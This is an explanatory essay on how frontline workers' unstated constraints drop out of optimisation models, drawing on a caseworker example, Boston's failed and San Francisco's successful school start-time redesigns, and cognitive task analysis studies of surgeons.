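# How frontline workers' unstated constraints get lost when their work is turned into planning objectives

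## From a practitioner's judgement to a planner's objective

Mathematical optimisation is a way of choosing, usually by computer, among more plans than a person could compare. Someone writes down what can vary, what must hold and what counts as better, and a program called a planner searches for the best plan on those terms. For example, the planner PAWS proposes patrol routes to rangers looking for poachers' snares, and ORION orders the stops on a delivery driver's round.

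Frontline practitioners such as rangers, drivers, nurses, doctors and caseworkers carry out the plans, and much of what guides them is not written in any manual. A driver knows which loading bay is blocked on market days, and a caseworker knows which family will not open the door to a stranger. A planner cannot use this knowledge until someone turns it into numbers and inequalities. If that step goes wrong, a plan can score very well and still be useless to the person who has to carry it out.

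### The parts of an optimisation model

*Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) sets out the standard form of an optimization problem. A decision is a list of numbers, x, whose entries are the decision variables. An objective f(x) gives every possible decision a score. Constraints, which are inequalities or equations in x, rule some decisions out, and the remaining decisions form the feasible set. The solution is the member of the feasible set with the best score. The decision variables, objective and constraints together make up the specification, and nothing outside it affects the solution. In the paper's transit example, a bus may be represented by a capacity, a route and a fuel level, with everything else about it left out.

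Constraints come in two strengths. A hospital manager has to cover every shift but can only try to respect a nurse's wish to avoid nights, as Goel, Alimohammadi and Daw (2026), in *ASTOR*, put it. Covering the shifts is a hard constraint, which no plan may break. The wish is a soft constraint, which a plan may break at a price. To write the price down, the builder of the model defines a violation v for each soft constraint, equal to zero when the plan respects it and larger the worse the breach. One common formula then has the planner

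minimise f₀(x) + Σ wᵢvᵢ(x),

where f₀ is the basic cost, such as money or hours, and each weight wᵢ fixes how much of that cost one unit of violation is worth. The alternative is a strict order of priority. The planner first makes the violations in the top tier as small as possible, then those in the next tier, and no gain lower down can buy back a loss higher up.

In the rules of the *Second International Nurse Rostering Competition (INRC-II)* (2015), a benchmark contest for rostering programs, the minimum number of nurses on a shift is a hard constraint. The preferred number is a soft constraint, and each nurse short of it adds a 30-point penalty. Making a nurse work only one day of a weekend, when she should work both days or neither, also adds 30 points. The rules therefore penalise leaving a ward one nurse below its preferred staffing and splitting somebody's weekend equally. That may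 be the right trade-off, but somebody had to choose it, and a ward sister who had never seen the number might have chosen another.

The objective is also hard to set because the outcome people care about often can't be measured. Builders then use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Laufer and colleagues recount a well-known failure in which an algorithm helped distribute health services to some 200 million Americans a year. The aim was to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm scored patients by their predicted health costs. Because access to care had historically differed by race, cost understated the needs of Black patients, and the algorithm directed fewer of them towards extra help.

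### A caseworker's six hours

In a constructed example, a caseworker has six hours and four families she could visit. Her agency has given each visit a score, already a proxy, for how much good it is likely to do, and has estimated how long it will take.

| Visit | Worth | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 1 |

The decision variables a, b, c and d each equal 1 if she makes the corresponding visit and 0 if she does not. The objective is to maximise 6a + 4b + 3c + 2d, and there is one hard constraint, 3a + 3b + 2c + d ≤ 6. Thirteen of the sixteen possible combinations fit into the six hours. The best is A, C and D, which fills the day exactly and scores 11.

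The caseworker would never have drawn up that plan. She does not put families A and C on the same day because they need the same interpreter, who takes one booking a day. She has done this for so long that she no longer thinks of it as a rule. Adding one line to the model, a + c ≤ 1, would change the top of the ranking.

| Plan | Hours | Score | Possible with one interpreter booking? |
|---|---|---|---|
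| A, C, D | 6 | 11 | No |
| A, B | 6 | 10 | Yes |
| B, C, D | 6 | 9 | Yes |
| A, D | 4 | 8 | Yes |

With the rule in place, the planner returns A and B, for a score of 10. The score of 11 without the rule was never achievable, though a manager comparing the two might conclude that the rule had made the plan worse. If the caseworker notices the clash before she sets out, she can switch to A and B herself. If she discovers it at C's door, after visiting A and D, she has two hours left and B needs three, so she finishes the day with a score of 8 and family C is still waiting.

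The interpreter rule is a tacit constraint, which is a limit or aim that practitioners follow in their work but that nobody has told the model's builders about. Without it, the model is misspecified, meaning that it represents a different problem from the one people wanted solved.

*AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar failure on the Los Angeles rail system, where transit police could not follow the schedules a planner gave them for catching fare evaders. Trains ran late, passengers fell ill, and an officer who stopped to help was soon in the wrong place for the rest of the shift. Any officer on those trains could have told the researchers that such interruptions were routine. The researchers rebuilt the model to allow for them, and in a 21-day trial in 2013 the new patrols caught significantly more evaders than the existing practice did. The trial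 compared the repaired planner with ordinary patrolling, not with the failed schedules, so it does not measure the effect of leaving interruptions out of the original model.

### Why so much goes unstated

The usual starting point is the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), "There are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to explain how, and may even hold a wrong theory of it. A medical student who has learnt the symptoms of a disease from a textbook cannot use them until he has practised at the bedside. Polanyi argued that skilled people rely on many particulars while attending to something else, such as the road or the patient, and know those particulars only through the whole they contribute to. If they turn their attention to the particulars, their performance suffers. He accepted that outside study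 can recover some of these particulars, as motion studies do, but thought such accounts were always incomplete.

If every tacit constraint were of this kind, there would be little point in asking practitioners anything. The interpreter rule is plainly not of this kind, since it takes one sentence to state. A finer classification helps here, and Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, supplies one. Collins, a sociologist of science, wanted to know why Western laboratories had needed about twenty years to repeat a Russian measurement of how long a sapphire crystal rings when struck. A Glasgow team managed it in 1999, after a week in Moscow and two visits from a Moscow colleague. Collins counts as tacit any knowledge that people can pass on by personal contact but that "cannot be, or have not been" put into words or diagrams, and he separates five varieties:

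- concealed knowledge, which people keep to themselves or have no room to print;
- mismatched salience, where the expert does not realise that the other party needs telling, and the other party does not know what to ask;
- ostensive knowledge, which takes pointing or showing;
- unrecognised knowledge, where the expert does something that matters without knowing that it matters;
- uncognised knowledge, such as a native speaker's grammar, which people acquire only by living with it.

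The caseworker's silence about the interpreter is an example of mismatched salience. The model builder doesn't know about the interpreter, so he can't ask, and she doesn't think to mention something so obvious. He would learn the rule if he asked a better question or spent a day in her car. A doctor's sense that a patient "looks wrong" is further down the list, and interviews may never make it possible to express that sense as a mathematical inequality.

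Practitioners also have their own reasons for leaving things unsaid. Lipsky's classic study of government, *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), covers teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public face to face and have wide discretion over what each person gets. Lipsky argued that their decisions, their routines and the devices they invent to cope with pressure "effectively become the public policies they carry out". Written rules do not remove this discretion, and they can enlarge it. The welfare regulations he describes were encyclopaedic and constantly changing, so staff could apply them only selectively. A builder who faithfully encoded such a rulebook would therefore not be modelling how the office actually worked.

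Lipsky doubted that anyone could eliminate frontline workers' discretion by programming their work. Many of the situations they face are too complicated to specify in advance, and the public wants officials to respond to individual circumstances as well as to be impartial. Planners now do a good deal of work that a reader in 1980 might have thought too complicated to program, so his claim is best read as a warning about what tends to get lost.

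He also saw faults in frontline judgement. Prison guards in his account file damaging reports on inmates for "silent insolence", and at their worst the coping devices amount to favouritism and stereotyping. Workers want to get through the caseload safely and protect their autonomy, and some of their shortcuts break agency policy, which gives them a motive for what Collins calls concealment. An unstated rule, once discovered, may therefore be one that the agency or its clients would rather not keep.

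### Four ways to lose a consideration

There are several points at which the interpreter rule could have dropped out on its way into the model.

Perhaps nobody asked anyone who knew about the constraint. The builder talked to the office manager, who knows the caseloads and working hours but has never booked an interpreter.

Or the builder did ask the caseworker, but she did not mention the constraint, for any of the reasons above. Builders know this loss well. *It Was a Magical Box* (2025) quotes one who said that 99 per cent of models lacked something from the customer's standpoint, and who recalled replying, "you didn't tell me that".

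The rule may also have been recorded in the interview notes but left out of the model. This can happen through carelessness, or because the model lacks a variable needed to express the rule. Suppose the interpreter could manage both families if C came after lunch. Then a + c ≤ 1 is too strict, and the true rule needs a variable for the time of day, which this model does not have. *TACIT* (2026) counts omitted variables, along with missing constraints and misaligned objectives, among the defects that result from unarticulated knowledge.

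Language models now do some of this encoding, and how well they do it depends heavily on how the problem is presented. On 355 written problems that distinguished requirements from preferences, the system built by Goel and colleagues reached the correct optimum 88.5 per cent of the time. *Opti-Agent-Bench* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents problems in the language of production managers, with some requirements left implicit, and found that omitting constraints was one of the agents' characteristic failures. Its example of a real request mentions the limit on quality inspection only at the end, after "Oh, and". The paper also notes that an optimisation model can lack a constraint and still give good answers as long as the constraint does not affect the result, so the caseworker's planner would look faultless on any day when A and C were not both on the list.

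Finally, a consideration can get into the model with the wrong weight. Suppose the builder treats the interpreter clash as a soft constraint with penalty w. The plan A, C, D now scores 11 − w against 10 for A and B, so with any weight below 1 the planner still recommends the impossible day. Anyone auditing the code would find the rule, but it has no effect on the plan. A limit that really cannot be broken should be a hard constraint. A true preference needs a numerical weight, which ordinary speech does not supply. When Goel and colleagues turned published nurse-rostering problems into prose, they replaced the weights 1, 2, 3 and 100 with "slightly prefers", "prefers", "strongly prefers" and "far more serious". A reader can recover the order of the weights from those words, but not that the largest was 100.

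All four losses can produce the same bad plan, A, C and D, but each needs a different repair: asking someone else, asking differently, changing the model's structure, or revising a number. The plan alone does not show which repair is needed.

### Value judgements in variables and constraints

So far the missing item has been a fact about an interpreter. Laufer and colleagues argue that specification involves value judgements as well as facts, from the first line. This is easiest to see in the objective. Scoring family A at 6 and family B at 4 treats a visit to A as doing 50% more good than a visit to B. An agency that cared most about children, or about preventing evictions, would have chosen different scores.

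Leaving a value out of a model may also be a judgement. In one hypothetical example, a shirt company's model minimises the cost of textiles and so recommends a new factory, where conditions turn out to be dangerous. The omission was careless if the designer did not know about the conditions, and deliberate if they did. The model is identical in both cases, so an auditor has to look at what people knew and decided. The same applies when an interview note never becomes a constraint in the model.

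It also matters whether a value becomes an objective or a constraint. A city can pay private firms to run its transport, and they will maximise profit while meeting a required level of access for poor neighbourhoods. Or it can run the service itself and maximise access within a budget. Both versions account for access and money, but the neighbourhoods may get very different services, because a constraint gives a planner no reason to do better than the minimum, and the best-scoring plan tends to be right at the limit. If the caseworker's agency adds a constraint that every family gets at least one visit a month, many families will get exactly one. Moving every value into the objective doesn't solve the problem either, since a car designed only for safety would stay parked.

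Their description of constraints as inflexible fits only hard constraints. A soft constraint with a well-chosen weight lets the planner rank one permitted plan above another. This answers part of their complaint, but the difficulty then lies in choosing the weight. Their paper is also conceptual and works from examples, several of them invented. It establishes that ordinary modelling choices can carry value judgements, but does not measure how often those judgements do harm.

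The choice of decision variables gets the least attention because it looks like mere description. Laufer and colleagues observe that it determines who is deciding and what is within their power. In the caseworker's model, the variables are her four visits, while her six hours and the single interpreter are fixed. The agency could make the plan worth 11 possible by hiring a second interpreter, but the model has no variable for hiring, so no plan will include it.

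## Deciding whose aims and limits the model should contain

Whether a builder hears of a constraint like the interpreter rule depends on whom he asks. The office manager can tell him what the agency wants, and the caseworker can tell him how her day really runs. Families know things that neither the manager nor the caseworker does. For example, they may know that a mother who works nights will sleep through a 10 a.m. visit.

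These people also want different things. The manager may want as many visits as possible, the caseworker may want a workload she can finish in a day, and family C may want a visit this week even if that means fewer visits overall. A planner takes one specification, so somebody has to decide whose requirements go into it and who settles conflicts between them. If nobody makes that decision openly, the model will contain the requirements of whoever commissioned it and whoever replied to the builder's questions.

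### Whom the builders talk to

*It Was a Magical Box* draws on interviews with 15 developers of optimisation models in the United States, whose projects included call centres, health care and farming. Their work had six stages: finding out what the client wanted, cleaning the client's data, writing the model as mathematics, turning it into code, checking its answers and putting it to use. The developers moved back and forth between these stages, and later stages often changed their understanding of the problem.

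The opening request was often vague and sometimes contradictory, and developers worked to clarify it through meetings, documents, emails and site visits. One consultant made a point of asking how the client would measure whether the project had delivered anything, and found that some clients needed to change their working practices and didn't need optimisation. Business leaders, engineers and end users each held part of the knowledge, and they sometimes disagreed. People with hands-on experience of the process could be hard to reach.

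Developers learned much of what the early conversations had missed by showing people a draft solution. A developer of school timetables said that a concrete proposal got people to ask, "does this actually work for me?" People may recognise a broken rule more easily than they can state one. The caseworker who never thought to mention the interpreter would see at once that A and C cannot share a day. Developers kept the examples small and drew pictures of them, because a full-sized solution was too large for anyone to inspect.

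The researchers interviewed only developers, six of them doctoral students, and no managers or end users. In these accounts, a "stakeholder" may be the executive who pays for the model or the worker who has to follow its schedule. A draft that satisfies the executive can still leave out the worker's unstated constraints.

### Asking people who need not answer

Developers who want to hear from frontline staff may have no way to make them talk. Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran, in *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority*, followed a team of AI developers for four years inside a large fashion company, which they call Weave. To build tools that would improve the company's internal processes, the developers had to learn from supply chain allocators, store managers and finance staff how the work was done. These staff worked in other departments, so the developers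 could not order them to attend a meeting. Earlier research that the paper reviews suggests that complaining to an expert's manager tends to backfire, and that experts may withhold information if they think the tool will replace them.

Narayanan and colleagues compare two projects by the same developers, one in which they drew out the expertise they needed and one in which they failed. The researchers point to how the company had organised the work; a difference in skill is unlikely, since the team was the same. The developers did better when it was clear which part of the company was responsible for a task, when the task was central to the experts' jobs, and when the experts all did it in much the same way. The developers then knew whom to ask and could learn most of what they needed from a few people.

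Booking interpreters would do badly on all these counts, because it is a side task that no department owns and every caseworker may have her own arrangement. A builder who interviewed two caseworkers could get two different rules, or none. Two projects in one firm are weak evidence for a general pattern. But if the pattern holds, builders will learn most about the official core of a job and least about the small arrangements around it, where I expect many tacit constraints to be.

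### Boston's school start times

The Boston school district reached many people before it changed its timetable, but the plan still collapsed within weeks. Boston staggers its schools' opening times so that one bus can serve several schools. In 2017 most schools still had the start times assigned to them in 1990. About 74 per cent of high school students started before 8 a.m., which paediatricians consider too early for teenagers, and a third of elementary pupils finished after 4 p.m. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won the district's contest to redesign the bus routes, then modelled the start times too.

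The district began with a survey in the autumn of 2016, in which parents and staff scored every quarter-hour from 7:00 to 9:30 on a scale from 1 to 7. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, describe rescaling each person's scores so that the favourite time counted as 1 and the least favourite as 0. They then averaged the results for each school, counting parents twice as much as staff, a ratio the district chose.

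Rescaling corrected for people who score everything high, but it also erased the difference between a parent who would rather avoid a 7:15 start and a parent who cannot be home when a school that starts at 7:15 lets out. If 7:15 is the worst time for both, both parents' scores for it become 0. The survey put a soft preference and a hard constraint on the same scale, and nobody could separate them afterwards.

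The district soon gave up on maximising this score. Parents disagreed within every school, so any start time would have had supporters and critics, and each extra point of average satisfaction could require dozens more buses. Officials turned to broader aims that people seemed to agree on. A consultation produced four: start more high school students after 8 a.m., let fewer elementary pupils out after 4 p.m., give priority to schools with many special education students, and put transport savings into classrooms. The district wanted to achieve all four equitably.

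The model combined such aims in a weighted sum, like the soft constraints in the previous section, and the district set the weights. Each objective's score is the sum of a penalty for every school at its assigned time and, where schools affect one another, a penalty for every pair. Bus costs depend on pairs because a bus can serve two schools only if their times are far enough apart. The team explored tens of thousands of trade-offs, and the district picked a timetable. The model included some very local knowledge. Large high schools near each other could not finish at the same time, because the crowds might make nearby transit stops unsafe.

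The plan did very well on the chosen objectives. The share of high school students starting before 8 would have fallen from 74 to 6 per cent, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4 from 33 to 15 per cent. Estimated savings were as high as $18 million. According to law professor Ellen Goodman's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019), around 54 per cent of students in each major racial and ethnic group would have started between 8 and 9, the slot families liked best, compared with at most 39 per cent of any group under the old times.

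The School Committee approved the new policy unanimously on 6 December 2017. *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) reported that the plan would change the start times of 84 per cent of the city's 125 schools and move 17 elementary schools by two hours or more. Some children would go from a 9:30 start to 7:15. Nearly 9,000 people signed a petition against the plan.

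Parents objected that small children who finished early in the afternoon would need paid care until somebody came home from work. One parent said care for two children would cost more than $700 a month, a third of the income of a family of four at the poverty line. Families with children at different schools faced up to three bus schedules. Some parents of teenagers complained that the later finish would cut into jobs and activities. The Boston branch of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) called the move "shameful", arguing that parents of colour were more often in low-wage jobs with little flexibility. Five city councillors asked the district to reconsider, and one of them, Michelle Wu, said that no school's schedule should shift by more than an hour from one year to the next.

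The superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the plan on 22 December. In a statement that WHDH's *Boston schools cancel new start times amid pushback* printed in full, he said the changes had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". He still considered the existing times inequitable and promised to consult more widely.

The district thought it had consulted widely, counting 18 months of outreach and 17 meetings, but parents called the effort underwhelming, according to the Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018). Goodman says the outreach reached about 10,000 people. But the meetings had not made clear how each family's day would change, and families could not try out the model. The developers in the interview study relied on showing people a draft and listening to their complaints. Most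 Boston families, by contrast, seem to have first seen a concrete timetable when the district was already committed to it.

The modellers' own account of what happened in Boston has changed. In the 2019 paper, Bertsimas and colleagues described a delay that would give the district time to adjust weights and constraints, and they called the families' concerns legitimate and possible to model. They also hoped that algorithms would free leaders from "the political whims of special interest groups". In *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026), Martin, one of the 2019 paper's three authors, wrote with Drossman and Jacquillat that the Boston effort failed because stakeholders felt excluded from the process.

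Boston did keep the same team's bus routes. The new routes took 50 buses off the road in the first year, although the algorithm had found a way to remove 120, and average riding times stayed the same. An official explained in Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* (2019) that staff run the program each summer and then change the result by hand during the year. Boston probably kept the routes because they required much less of families, and because people who knew the city could correct them.

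### A spreadsheet in San Francisco

In December 2020, San Francisco's school district asked Delarue for help with the same problem. UVA Darden's *Optimization for School Schedules* gives his account. A new California law barred high schools from starting before 8:30 and middle schools before 8:00, and San Francisco's schedule did not comply. The district had 133 schools with as many as 18 different start times.

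This time Delarue, Zhen Lian and Martin gave up looking for the best timetable. They used a much rougher estimate of bus costs, good enough to rule out schedules that would far exceed the budget, which cut the time to produce a schedule from 30 minutes in Boston to tens of seconds. They then built a spreadsheet in which policymakers could tick boxes for the constraints they cared about and see the best schedules that remained. Officials could find out what a rule would cost without sending the researchers a request and waiting for the next meeting. The researchers came to think that this independence mattered more than a faster algorithm.

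By April 2021 the district had settled on start times of 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30. The schedule also aligned the finishing times of many neighbouring elementary schools so that their teachers could train together, an aim an outsider would be unlikely to guess. The changes went ahead at all 133 schools, and the district saved nearly $5.5 million a year on buses.

In a survey a year later, families were mildly satisfied on average, at 3.26 on a scale where 3 is neutral and 5 is very satisfied, according to *Surprise?* (2023), a summary of the results. African American respondents averaged 2.98 and American Indian respondents 2.90, both just below neutral.

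The spreadsheet may not explain the whole difference between the two cities. California law already required later start times for teenagers, so San Francisco could debate only how to introduce them. Its schools were also teaching online that year, and families had to rebuild their routines for the reopening anyway. It is unclear how widely the tool was used outside the district's offices. Drossman and colleagues list parents and principals among the users of the interactive tools, while the abstract of *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, by Delarue, Lian and Martin, refers to policymakers. If officials did most of the exploring, San Francisco improved the conversation between managers and modellers but left families in roughly the same position as Boston's.

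Some experimental evidence supports the back-and-forth itself. Drossman and colleagues had language models play principals, parents and officials in a small version of the San Francisco problem, with ten schools and three possible start times. Each simulated person rated schedules by a hidden formula but talked about them the way a real person might. An AI agent with access to optimisation software tried to find the schedule that suited them best. It succeeded 65 per cent of the time in a conversation and 17 per cent of the time in a single exchange, even though the simulated person tried to say everything relevant at the start. Real people may be harder to read than a fixed formula. The agent also had to satisfy only one person at a time, so the experiment has no bearing on what to do when parents want incompatible things.

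### A missing constraint or a conflict of interests

Suppose three schools share one bus, so one must start at 7:30, one at 8:30 and one at 9:30. The families at schools X and Y do not mind which of them starts first, but the after-school club at X opens at 2:00, and a 7:30 start would put its pupils on the street half an hour before that. A planner that is missing this constraint may well give X the 7:30 slot. Once somebody mentions the club, the planner swaps X and Y, and nobody is worse off.

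Now suppose that the families at all three schools want 8:30. Each of the six possible timetables disappoints two schools, however many parents the builder interviews. This is a conflict of interests. More information can make it clearer, but the district still has to either pay for more buses or decide who loses.

Boston's trouble looks in part like a missing constraint. Families had limits on how far their day could move, and the plan exceeded them. The mathematics could have accommodated such limits. The technical appendix by Bertsimas and colleagues lists a penalty for moving a school away from its present time among the terms they explored with the district, and shows how to allow for after-school programmes. Wu's one-hour limit would have been even simpler to include, because the model already had a list of permitted times for each school and the builder could have deleted those outside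 the limit. Joi Ito, then a professor at MIT, similarly argues in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* that extra constraints could have ruled out the 1:30 dismissals that exasperated parents.

Ito's essay is also one of the main sources for the opposite view. He had signed an article against the plan, but changed his mind after the modellers showed him a photograph of the protesters. Nearly all of them were white, while about 15 per cent of families in the school system were. On this reading, the model worked as intended. It moved good start times from families who had long had them to other families, and those who stood to lose protested. Goodman thinks that the losers in a redistribution will probably object however well it is explained, and that a more stable plan would have been less equitable. The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like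 the answer* (2018) called the dispute "a fundamentally human conflict".

I think both readings are partly right, and the best evidence is the NAACP's opposition. Its complaint was about after-school care and inflexible jobs, which constrain poorer households. If the dispute had only been about privileged families defending their advantages, I would have expected a civil rights organisation to be on the other side. The modellers had little information about these constraints. Survey response rates were lower at schools with more disadvantaged students, and according to the appendix, it was unclear whether poorer families needed different times for their younger children because of their working hours. The district was therefore trying to help these families without knowing what they could manage.

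More consultation would still not have given every family a start time that suited them, because the model set one time per school, whatever the weights, and the parents within each school disagreed. Limiting every change to an hour would have spared the families who faced the largest shifts, but it would probably have required more buses or made more teenagers start before 8.

One way to tell a missing constraint from a conflict between groups is to add the constraint people say was left out, solve again, and see who objects to the new plan. If the complaints fade and no others replace them, the constraint was missing. If a different group objects, there is a conflict. Boston withdrew its plan without doing this in public, so nobody knows how much of the opposition a less disruptive timetable would have removed.

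Someone needs the authority to settle conflicts, but frontline staff may be no more willing than parents to accept the result, as Dutch rail crews showed in a dispute over their duties. In Boston, the School Committee voted for the criteria, the district chose the timetable, and protest decided the outcome. Deciding by protest favours people who can get to a meeting. Keeping the old times also meant choosing weights, since it put stability above everything else and left most high school students starting before 8 a.m.

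Ito suggests deliberative polling, in which a representative group of residents spends several days debating the priorities before anyone sets them. Goodman would add a procedure for families unhappy with the result, including a tool that shows how changing one school's hours would affect all the others.

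## Getting practitioners to state what they know

Once the builder has found the right caseworker and she is happy to talk, he can hold an open interview. He asks a broad question, such as how she decides whom to visit, lets her answer at length, follows up on whatever is unclear, and reads his summary back to her. This takes little effort and works well for things she already has words for, like the official procedure and complaints she has made before, but badly for anything she does without thinking. When asked how she knows what is causing a problem, an expert may reply, "I just see the pattern", as Yu and Zhao (2026) put it in *4D-ARE*, a proposal for specifying business AI agents.

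### How much surgeons leave out

Several research teams have measured these gaps in surgery, where experts have to describe their procedures whenever they teach. For *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three colorectal surgeons, all with a reputation as outstanding teachers, teaching a colonoscopy to junior residents. They asked the surgeons to think aloud as thoroughly as they could, and afterwards to go through the procedure again from memory and add anything they had missed. An investigator then reviewed the film and questioned each surgeon about the decisions they had made. From these interviews the team drew up a checklist of 26 essential steps and 16 decision points, such as how hard one can push without causing harm, and marked off what each surgeon had said while teaching.

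| Surgeon | Said what to do | Explained how to do it | Described the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% of steps | 50% of steps | 43% of decisions |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert an emergency shunt in the femoral artery. Four described it from memory and left out nearly 70 per cent of the necessary decisions. Five others had instruments and visual aids, which helped them remember more of the steps. The tenth, chosen at random, had a structured interview like those in the colonoscopy study and gave a description about 70 per cent more complete and accurate than the rest. Only one surgeon was interviewed this way, so the difference could be due to the surgeon rather than the interview.

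*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) covers cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening of the airway through the neck. Three surgeons taught the procedure on film, and the researchers compared what they said with a list of 46 items compiled from interviews with three other surgeons. On average, the teachers left out 10 of the 14 items of clinical knowledge, 14 of the 27 actions and 3.6 of the 5 decisions. In later interviews, they recalled an average of 20 of the 46 items unaided and 31 with prompting. The average expert therefore still missed 15 items after prompting, which is a strong reason to interview more than one person.

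Yates, Feldon and Clark state in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills* that, as a general rule, experts omit about 70 per cent of their decisions when they describe a complex task. The figure fits these studies, where omissions range from 57 to 75 per cent, but they cover only three procedures and the unaided descriptions of at most ten surgeons. It may not hold for drivers or caseworkers.

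The counting also has weaknesses. Sullivan and colleagues found no agreed list of colonoscopy steps, so a single analyst made one from interviews with the same three surgeons. A step that all three forgot both times therefore doesn't count as an omission, and a step that only one of them considers essential counts against the other two. Some omissions may also be deliberate, because the surgeons were teaching beginners. In *Utilization of a cognitive task analysis* (2012), surgeons asked what to teach about removing an appendix picked 6 decision points for junior residents and 13 for senior ones. Sullivan and colleagues asked for the second description partly to allow for this, and it was incomplete too, but their percentages come from the teaching alone.

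Despite these doubts, the pattern should worry model builders. Surgeons mentioned actions more readily than the decisions behind them, and a tacit constraint is usually part of a decision, such as whether the bowel is clean enough to continue.

### Cognitive task analysis

The structured interviews in these studies are a form of cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for finding out what skilled people notice, judge and decide as they work. Militello (2026), in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, traces the term to the late 1970s. Machines were taking over repetitive jobs, and the older kind of task analysis, which recorded visible behaviour, missed much of what was left for people to do. In 1998 she and Robert Hutton published a simplified version for people without a background in psychology. It has three parts, which an interviewer can use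 separately:

- **Task diagram.** The practitioner breaks the job into three to six steps and says which ones take difficult thinking. The interviewer draws the steps and circles the hard ones. This takes about 20 minutes.
- **Knowledge audit.** The interviewer asks for examples of particular skills, such as noticing that something is wrong, improvising, or coping with unreliable equipment. For each example he asks what the practitioner noticed, what she did and why it is difficult.
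- **Simulation interview.** The practitioner works through an invented but realistic case and picks out the main events. The interviewer asks how she read the situation at each one and what mistakes a newcomer might make.

The builder could hand the caseworker the list of four families and ask what a new colleague would get wrong. She is much more likely to mention the interpreter when asked this than when asked how she plans her day.

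Militello tested whether beginners could use these methods. After a six-hour workshop, 23 graduate students interviewed firefighters or naval electronic warfare technicians. The results suggested that the students could gather relevant and accurate material, but the test did not measure how much they missed.

The critical decision method is older and takes more skill. According to Gary Klein's *Critical Decision Method*, Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco developed it in 1988 in a project with fireground commanders for the US Army Research Institute. An interview can spend two hours on a single incident:

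1. Ask for a real, unusual incident in which the practitioner's own judgement mattered.
2. Let her tell the story, then agree a timeline.
3. Return to each turning point and ask what she noticed, what she thought it meant, and what she did.
4. Ask which other actions she considered and why she rejected them.

Cognitive task analysis is good at recovering the cues behind a judgement like "this patient looks wrong". *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills* (1995) covers nurses who must catch a bowel infection in premature babies that kills 20 to 40 per cent of the infants who get it. The early signs are subtle, and several of them mean little alone but point to trouble when they occur together. A system builder who asked nurses about one sign at a time could miss the combinations that matter.

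In one study Militello cites, independent nurses judged the findings of such interviews accurate and useful, and the interviews brought out expertise missing from the training materials. In another study, people described the same incidents in the same way three and five months later, which shows that their accounts were consistent but not necessarily correct.

The method tends to miss routine because it starts from unusual events. If the caseworker's rule about the interpreter has always worked, she has no incident to describe. The builder would do better to go through an ordinary workday with her or use the knowledge audit.

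Cognitive task analysis is also slow. The colonoscopy study took three surgeons about 30 hours, and Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate of 30 to 35 hours for every hour of expertise captured. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, a surgical guideline, calls for three to six months and typically more than 15 experts. Militello, Salwei and colleagues, in *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation*, included 102 anaesthesiologists, but few organisations have the realistic simulators they used.

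The interviews should also cover every role. *Stepwise development of a simulation environment for operating room teams* describes an operation in which a surgeon injects cement into a damaged vertebra. The analysis found 21 sub-steps for surgeons, 20 for nurses and 22 for anaesthetists. Surgeons and nurses had 18 in common, but anaesthetists shared only 5 with either. A builder who interviewed only surgeons would miss most of the anaesthetists' sub-steps.

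### Watching the work

Observation can reveal constraints that practitioners don't think to mention. The builder spends several shifts with a practitioner, writes down what she does and when, compares his notes with the official procedure, and asks about every difference. Some researchers have joined ranger patrols for this reason. Someone who spends a day in a delivery van might notice a blocked loading bay or a phone call to a customer.

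The builder has to decide when to ask questions. Blackhall points out in *iViewExpert* that talking during a task distracts the expert, while her memory of it afterwards can be biased. The expert can instead wear a head-mounted camera and then discuss the recording, a method firefighting and aviation trainers already use. The recording shows what she saw and helps her remember what she was thinking.

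Observers miss rare events and also things that practitioners avoid doing. A builder who watches the caseworker visit families A and B has no reason to notice that she never visits A and C on the same day. To see that, he would need months of records or have to ask her about plans she didn't choose.

### Comparing plans and criticising drafts

A builder who knows everything the caseworker cares about may still not know how much each thing matters to her. Pairwise comparison is a way to find out without asking her for numbers. The builder shows her two possible outcomes and asks which she prefers. Each answer narrows the range of weights that could explain her choices.

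Say the caseworker likes to keep some time free for writing up her notes, and the builder wants to know how many points, t, a free hour is worth to her. Visits A and B together score 10 points and fill the day. A with D scores 8 and leaves two hours free. If she prefers A with D, then 8 + 2t > 10, so t > 1. He then asks her to choose between A with D and A alone, which scores 6 and leaves three hours free. If she still prefers A with D, then 8 + 2t > 6 + 3t, so t < 2. He could learn whether t is above or below 4/3 from a third choice, between A with B and A alone.

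The same approach works with several weights at once, though it takes more questions. It can also distinguish a hard constraint from a strong preference. If the caseworker rejects every plan that pairs A with C, no matter how many points the builder adds to the plan, the builder should make the rule against that pairing a hard constraint.

Her answers can only reflect what the builder shows her. If he gives her scores and hours without the families' names, she can't tell him about the interpreter. People also contradict themselves, especially when two plans differ in many ways, so he should vary only one or two things within each pair of plans and repeat a few pairs to check that her answers are consistent.

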